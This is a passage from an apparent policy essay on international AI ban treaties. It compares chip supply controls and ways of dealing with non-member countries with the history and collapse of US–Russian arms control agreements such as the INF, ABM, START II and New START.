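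Building chips at home is a much slower way around the controls. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If China has managed only this much, a smaller country is unlikely to build a competitive chip industry within a few years.

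*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Denying chips to China puts less pressure on its government if it is already restricting imports.

Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for supply controls than smuggling. Epoch AI's best guess is that in two years, about eight H100s will do what takes 780 today. Nobody could keep eight chips out of a country. Supply controls could plausibly hold back the largest training runs for several years, but they can't enforce a low limit on outsiders for long.

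### What to ask of outsiders

Governments could deal with outsiders in at least four ways:

| Approach | What it asks of outsiders | What they get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wide treaty from the start | To accept the limits when everyone else does | A say in the terms | Slow, and any important country can hold out |
| Two founders, with others invited | To accept terms that others wrote | Whatever the founders offer | Outsiders may refuse, as in 2007 |
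| Supply controls on non-members | To join or go without chips | Access to chips if they join | Leaks, resentment and cheaper training |
| A clause that reopens the deal | Nothing | Freedom to develop AI | The ban may simply lapse |

The political scientists Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz recommended the first approach in a 2018 column for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argued that the INF Treaty might have had a better chance if China and other powers had belonged to it, and that negotiators should include as many relevant countries as possible early on. They acknowledged that the failed 2007 proposal to widen the treaty showed how hard this is. A large membership can also make a treaty harder to amend. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, one country's objection would defeat an amendment to the main text.

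The second approach is quicker, and the failure of 2007 is only weak evidence against it. China would have given up the most under that proposal, whereas the founders would give up the most under an AI ban. Other countries would mainly give up the hope of catching up, which is a smaller sacrifice while they are far behind, so the founders would do better to invite them at the start than twenty years later.

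Outsiders would still have grounds to refuse. The founders would keep their chips and existing models, so the ban would preserve their lead.

The draft treaty uses supply controls to push countries into joining. Article I says that only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A treaty can't by itself bind a country that hasn't joined, so the drafters rely on other articles to make this work:

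- Under Article VI, the new agency would normally refuse sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, and normally approve sales of chips between members.
- Article X encourages members to watch for dangerous AI work in non-member countries and share what they find.
- Article XII allows the same last-resort sabotage and attacks against non-members as against members.

Article VI of the draft would bar members from selling advanced chips to non-members without the agency's approval. It counts any chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better as advanced. That technology is about fifteen years old, so the rule would reach well beyond AI to the chips in ordinary phones and laptops. Few countries could do without these chips, so most would have a strong reason to join. But the rule could also push several holdouts to build a supply chain together where inspectors couldn't see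 it.

The draft offers more than the 2007 proposal did. Members would get a fairly reliable supply of AI chips and could win one of ten elected seats on the council. They would not get the same access to chipmaking equipment, because the agency would first weigh the risk of their diverting it or leaving the treaty. A country that wanted its own chip industry might see that as permanent second-class membership. The threat of force would be least believable against nuclear powers such as France and India, which have many skilled AI researchers.

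Ferguson thinks the United States and China could keep some order among smaller powers if they cooperated, but opposes an AI treaty between them, arguing that it would need universal compliance and that reliable verification is nearly impossible. A ban meant to keep two rivals level would not need universal compliance, because it could tolerate a few weak outsiders. The objection is much more serious for MIRI's ban, because its drafters believe that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

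Blair and Schwartz also proposed a "Changing Circumstances Clause". Any party could invoke it to start a renegotiation period, and the treaty would lapse if the parties did not agree on new terms. An AI agreement could tie the clause to an outsider acquiring a set number of chips, such as 100,000 H100s. Governments could estimate chip numbers from customs records, satellite images and power use, usually before anyone had trained a model on the chips. A trigger based on what the outsider's model can do would come later, and the outsider would have no duty to let anyone test the model.

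If the INF Treaty had contained such a clause, the United States could have used it as China's missile force grew. The two parties might then have agreed to allow themselves a limited number of missiles. The clause would not have given China any new reason to disarm.

In an AI ban, such a clause would suit governments that mainly fear falling behind, because they could relax the limits together before an outsider overtook them. Governments that share MIRI's fear would want to stop the outsider rather than join it, so the clause would not suit them. A founding country that regretted signing could also abuse the clause by quietly helping a friendly country reach the trigger.

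## How other two-country bans ended

During the Cold War and just after it, the United States and Moscow made three other agreements that banned types of weapons. They covered most forms of missile defense, multiple warheads on land-based missiles, and some short-range nuclear weapons. Two have ended and the third has partly eroded, but none failed in quite the same way as the INF Treaty.

### Missile defense, 1972 to 2002

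The Krasnoyarsk radar violated the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, which was partly a category ban and partly a cap. Neither country could defend its whole territory against long-range missiles, or develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Each could have two fixed sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Supporters reasoned that a country able to stop retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through.

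The two sides checked compliance only with national technical means, without on-site inspections. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them, and they set up a commission for disputes.

As Maurer (2018) recounts in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, some of President Richard Nixon's advisers wanted a total ban on missile defenses, which they said would be easier to verify because it would also outlaw testing. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep a site and continue testing. They expected American technology to produce far better defenses than the Soviet Union could build. But Congress was reluctant to pay for them, and in August 1969 the first phase of an American system passed the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. A treaty that held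 back the Soviet program therefore suited Laird and Packard for the time being. American officials also insisted on a withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary.

The treaty defined a missile defense as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, which left room to argue about whether it covered newer technology such as lasers. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed tests of such technology, contrary to the traditional reading. The treaty survived that dispute, partly because the technology wasn't ready to test. The treaty also didn't make clear how to tell a banned defense from a permitted one against shorter-range missiles. The two governments agreed on a dividing line in 1997, but Congress never voted on it.

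President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. Neither his remarks nor the diplomatic note, both reproduced in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, accused Russia of cheating. The note said other states and groups were acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and several states were developing long-range missiles to carry them. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia because Russia could penetrate missile defenses. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, after almost 30 years.

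Unlike China, which was building the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, the states that worried Bush were not building the banned technology. But their missiles made missile defense more useful to the United States, which had little reason to fear a Russian missile defense. A ban can evidently end without any violation once one party wants the weapon for use against other countries and no longer minds if its rival has it too.

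Bush's stated reason only partly explains the withdrawal. The ban had lasted while neither country gave up much by keeping it. Podvig and Woolf point out that both countries doubted the value of missile defenses even before they signed, because the systems were expensive and worked poorly. Maurer finds that by the late 1990s many American conservatives had concluded that the technology was ready for serious testing, and calls the withdrawal in some ways the "natural culmination" of what Laird and Packard had intended.

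### Multiple warheads on land-based missiles

A silo-based missile with ten warheads is an attractive target, since an attacker might destroy all ten with one or two of its own. In a crisis, the owner has reason to fire the missile before losing it. START II, signed in 1993, would have removed this incentive by banning land-based missiles with more than one warhead.

Submarines are harder to find, so their missiles could still carry several warheads each, up to a total of 1,750 submarine warheads per side, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (1993)*. Russia gave up more under the ban because it relied more heavily on large land-based missiles.

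START II had the most thorough inspection plan of the three agreements. Besides the inspections already in place under the first START treaty, it would have let inspectors confirm that the largest missiles and their canisters were destroyed and their silos converted. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-10* notes that Russians could also have looked into the weapons bays of the American B-2 stealth bomber, although the United States could have covered the bomber's most sensitive parts.

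None of these extra inspections took place, because the treaty never came into force. The US Senate approved it in January 1996, but the Russian parliament delayed. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* describes Russian worries that American missile defenses might be able to stop a Russian force that had lost its multiple-warhead missiles, and that NATO was taking in new members closer to Russia's borders.

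In 1997 the two governments tried to rescue the treaty by moving the deadline for reductions from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007 and adding agreements on missile defense. Russia's parliament approved START II in April 2000, but on different terms from those the US Senate had approved. According to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*, the Russian law made the treaty's entry into force depend on American approval of the whole 1997 package. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that President Bill Clinton's administration had not sent the package to the Senate, largely because Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had indicated that the missile-defense part would be rejected.

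On 14 June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. In *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, Boese (2002) called the declaration more symbolic than substantive, since the treaty was unlikely ever to take effect and the two presidents had signed a new one three weeks earlier. But countries are not supposed to undermine a treaty they have signed, even before it enters into force, and the declaration removed that obligation. START II would have banned the RS-24, the multiple-warhead missile that Russia tested in 2007.

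### The pledges of 1991 and 1992

The third ban rested on pledges rather than a treaty. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises the next month, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. The pledges banned some categories of weapons and restricted where others could be deployed.

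Because the presidents simply announced what they would do, they could act without years of negotiation. But they didn't agree on data exchanges, inspections, a commission or common definitions. The pledges also had no expiry date or withdrawal clause, so it is hard to say when a country has abandoned them.

Ford says the United States did what it promised, while Russia kept a great many of the weapons it had said it would dismantle. Russia has said it cut its stock of short-range nuclear weapons by about three quarters from the Soviet level. Both statements could be true, because Russia could have made that cut and still kept weapons it had promised to dismantle. Without an agreed inventory, outsiders can't tell how much of its promise Russia fulfilled.

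The United States has also moved away from its pledge. In 2018 it announced a submarine-launched nuclear cruise missile, which would bring back a kind of weapon it had removed after 1991. By February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, was calling Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

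The pledges led to the removal of weapons, which START II never did despite its elaborate inspection plan. But when distrust later returned, neither government could prove that it had kept its pledges or that the other had broken them.

### The four causes compared

The table shows how far the four problems that troubled the INF Treaty contributed to the end or decay of each ban:

| Ban | Inspection | Definition | Dispute handling | Outside states |
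|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Contributed: no right to visit the places in dispute | Contributed: range was hard to observe | Contributed: six years without agreement | Contributed: China's missiles |
| ABM Treaty | No clear role, although there were no inspections | Minor: arguments over new technology | No role at the end; an earlier dispute was settled | Main stated reason, but over their missiles, not their defenses |
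| START II | No role: the extra inspections never began | No clear role | No role: never in force | Indirect, through the ABM Treaty |
| Pledges of 1991–92 | Major: no inspections | Contributed: no agreed text | Major: no forum | No clear role |

No single cause was important in every case, and good inspection did not predict that a treaty would last. The ABM Treaty lasted almost as long as the INF Treaty without any inspections, while START II had detailed inspection rules and never took effect. Inspection seems to matter most when one side has a reason to cheat and the other would care if it did.

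The cases were also more connected than the table suggests, because a ban between two rivals can fail over a dispute about a different weapon. Disagreement over missile defense blocked START II for years, and the end of the ABM Treaty led to its final collapse.

### Whether limits on numbers last longer

New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads instead of banning a class of weapon. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In ten of these, inspectors could go to a base at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads.

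The inspections worked well for nine years. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* counts 328 inspections from February 2011, about as many as the treaty allowed. They stopped in spring 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access. It then called off a meeting of the treaty's commission.

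In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing inspections. But it also judged that Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess was not militarily significant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that such a judgment is easier to make under a cap than under a ban, because a few extra warheads change little when each side already has more than a thousand.

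Russia suspended its participation the next month. The United States said the treaty did not allow suspension, while Russia cited the general law of treaties. *End of New START*, from the Vienna research center VCDNP, explains that in practice Russia stopped the inspections and data exchanges but remained bound by the numerical limits.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, and Trump at first called this a good idea. But in January Trump said, "If it expires, it expires", quoted in Meduza's *The last nuclear guardrail falls this week* (2026), and the United States never formally answered Putin. The Trump administration wants a broader agreement that covers China's growing arsenal and all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones in the 1991–92 pledges. China said that Russia and the United States should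 cut their arsenals first. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps toward limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept a limit because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. Xi's published remarks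 left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks, which may be a small opening for negotiations.

Comparing how long the agreements lasted seems at first to favor bans:

| Agreement | Kind of limit | Time in force | Years with inspections | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Ban, with a small permitted system | Almost 30 years | 0 | American withdrawal |
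| INF Treaty | Ban | 31 years | 13 | American withdrawal |
| START I | Cap | 15 years | 15 | Expired |
| New START | Cap | 15 years | 9 | Expired |

But both caps had end dates and neither ban did, so the difference in how long they lasted is weak evidence of how sturdy they were. START I expired when its 15-year term ran out, although the parties could have extended it five years at a time. New START ran for its original ten years and the one five-year extension it permitted. In its last years, though, New START had the same problems as the INF Treaty: hostility between the two governments, an end to inspections, and American concern about China, which had never joined.

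A cap seems to end more gently than a ban. A treaty can expire without either side accusing the other of cheating, and both can keep to the old limit without a new agreement, as Lavrov offered to do. They could also informally observe a ban, as Russia said it would after the INF Treaty ended, but a single confirmed missile would show that a side had broken its promise, whereas a cap leaves room for small errors and doubts.

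### What a count of treaties can show

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 about 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals spent two days working with it, and the Centre published some of the results.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for how thoroughly they provided for verification. The score combines six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2, while how automatically inspections begin and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions for satellites count for less, but the article does not give their weights. Readers can change all the weights in an online tool.

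START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The five-point gap between START I and the INF Treaty means little, since different weights could widen or reverse it. All three scored far above the Biological Weapons Convention, at 18.82, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed, at 13.82.

The scores do not predict how long an agreement will last. The three highest-scoring agreements have all ended, and the United States left the fourth, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82), after three years. The biological and seabed treaties are still in force. Governments demanded inspections for weapons that their rivals valued, but few countries wanted to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, so that ban needed little checking. The pattern therefore doesn't show that inspections shorten a treaty's life. A treaty can also remain in force while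 a member secretly breaks it, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons program.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight. Nearly 40% had none. The others let members raise concerns, had them report on themselves, or gave an independent body the right to check compliance. They counted 17 agreements of this last type from the 1990s and none from the 2000s.

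The 40% finding is useful because it shows that governments often sign agreements without any means of checking them. The top category is less reliable because it includes the INF Treaty and START, even though American and Russian inspectors checked each other and there was no independent body. The count also gives a treaty on the largest nuclear arsenals the same weight as a minor regional agreement.

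Neither analysis can establish whether two-country bans tend to fail. As a rough illustration, if each ban had an even chance of collapsing, the INF Treaty, the ABM Treaty and START II would all collapse one time in eight by luck alone. Since START II fell largely because the ABM Treaty did, it is fairer to count two collapses, which would happen one time in four. The same two countries also made all of these bans, so the record can't separate the weaknesses of two-country bans from changes in one relationship.

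### Three explanations

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues that conflicting aims doom such agreements. He says the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while Russia and China want to overturn it and so will not accept limits that stand in their way. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when countries need it least. The oldest surviving example, an 1817 agreement between the United States and Britain to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, fits Gray's view. It has lasted because the United States and Canada have no wish to fight.

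This explanation fits Russia's conduct over the 9M729, and perhaps also its offer to prolong New START. Vasily Kashin, a professor in Moscow quoted by Meduza, said Russia didn't need an arms race because it already had an advantage. But the Soviet Union destroyed its SS-20s despite conflicting aims. Trachtenberg also mainly blames America's rivals, whereas Laird and Packard saw the ABM Treaty as a way to gain an advantage, and the United States withdrew from it.

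Other analysts think arms control depends on political openings, such as the thaw that Podvig and Woolf say made the INF Treaty possible. Wan, Tefera and colleagues describe a "window" in the late Cold War, now closed, when the two sides were highly vulnerable to each other but had begun to trust each other.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, disagree, arguing that rivals have reached agreements in good times and bad, and that violations need not prevent new agreements. The United States negotiated the INF Treaty while accusing the Soviet Union of breaking two earlier agreements, and the Krasnoyarsk dispute was still unresolved when the treaty was signed. They are right about the violations, but the INF Treaty is weaker evidence that rivals can agree in bad times, because the talks began in a tense period and succeeded only after Gorbachev took power. START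 II is a problem for the opposite view, because the two presidents signed it when relations were unusually good, but the good relations didn't last long enough to bring it into force.

The third explanation is that agreements end once they have served their purpose. Maurer describes American officials who saw arms control as a temporary way to slow a rival or wait for better technology. In their view, the end of the ABM Treaty was not a failure. This explanation fits the ABM Treaty better than the INF Treaty, whose American negotiators wanted to get rid of the missiles for good.

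Yet people can judge the INF Treaty a success without believing that anyone planned for it to end. Ford does so because it brought two decades without the missiles. He also credits it with helping the superpowers out of the Cold War, although the experts cited by Podvig and Woolf would put more weight on how the easing of the Cold War helped bring about the treaty. The treaty kept the missiles out when a war in Europe would have been most dangerous, and they would have been harder to control once the Soviet Union began to break up.

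Critics answer that the ban later put the United States at a disadvantage, because it had no comparable missiles when Russia and China did. The disadvantage was small at first and grew with China's missile force. If the American account of the 9M729 is right, Russia was also breaking the ban from about 2008 while the United States complied.
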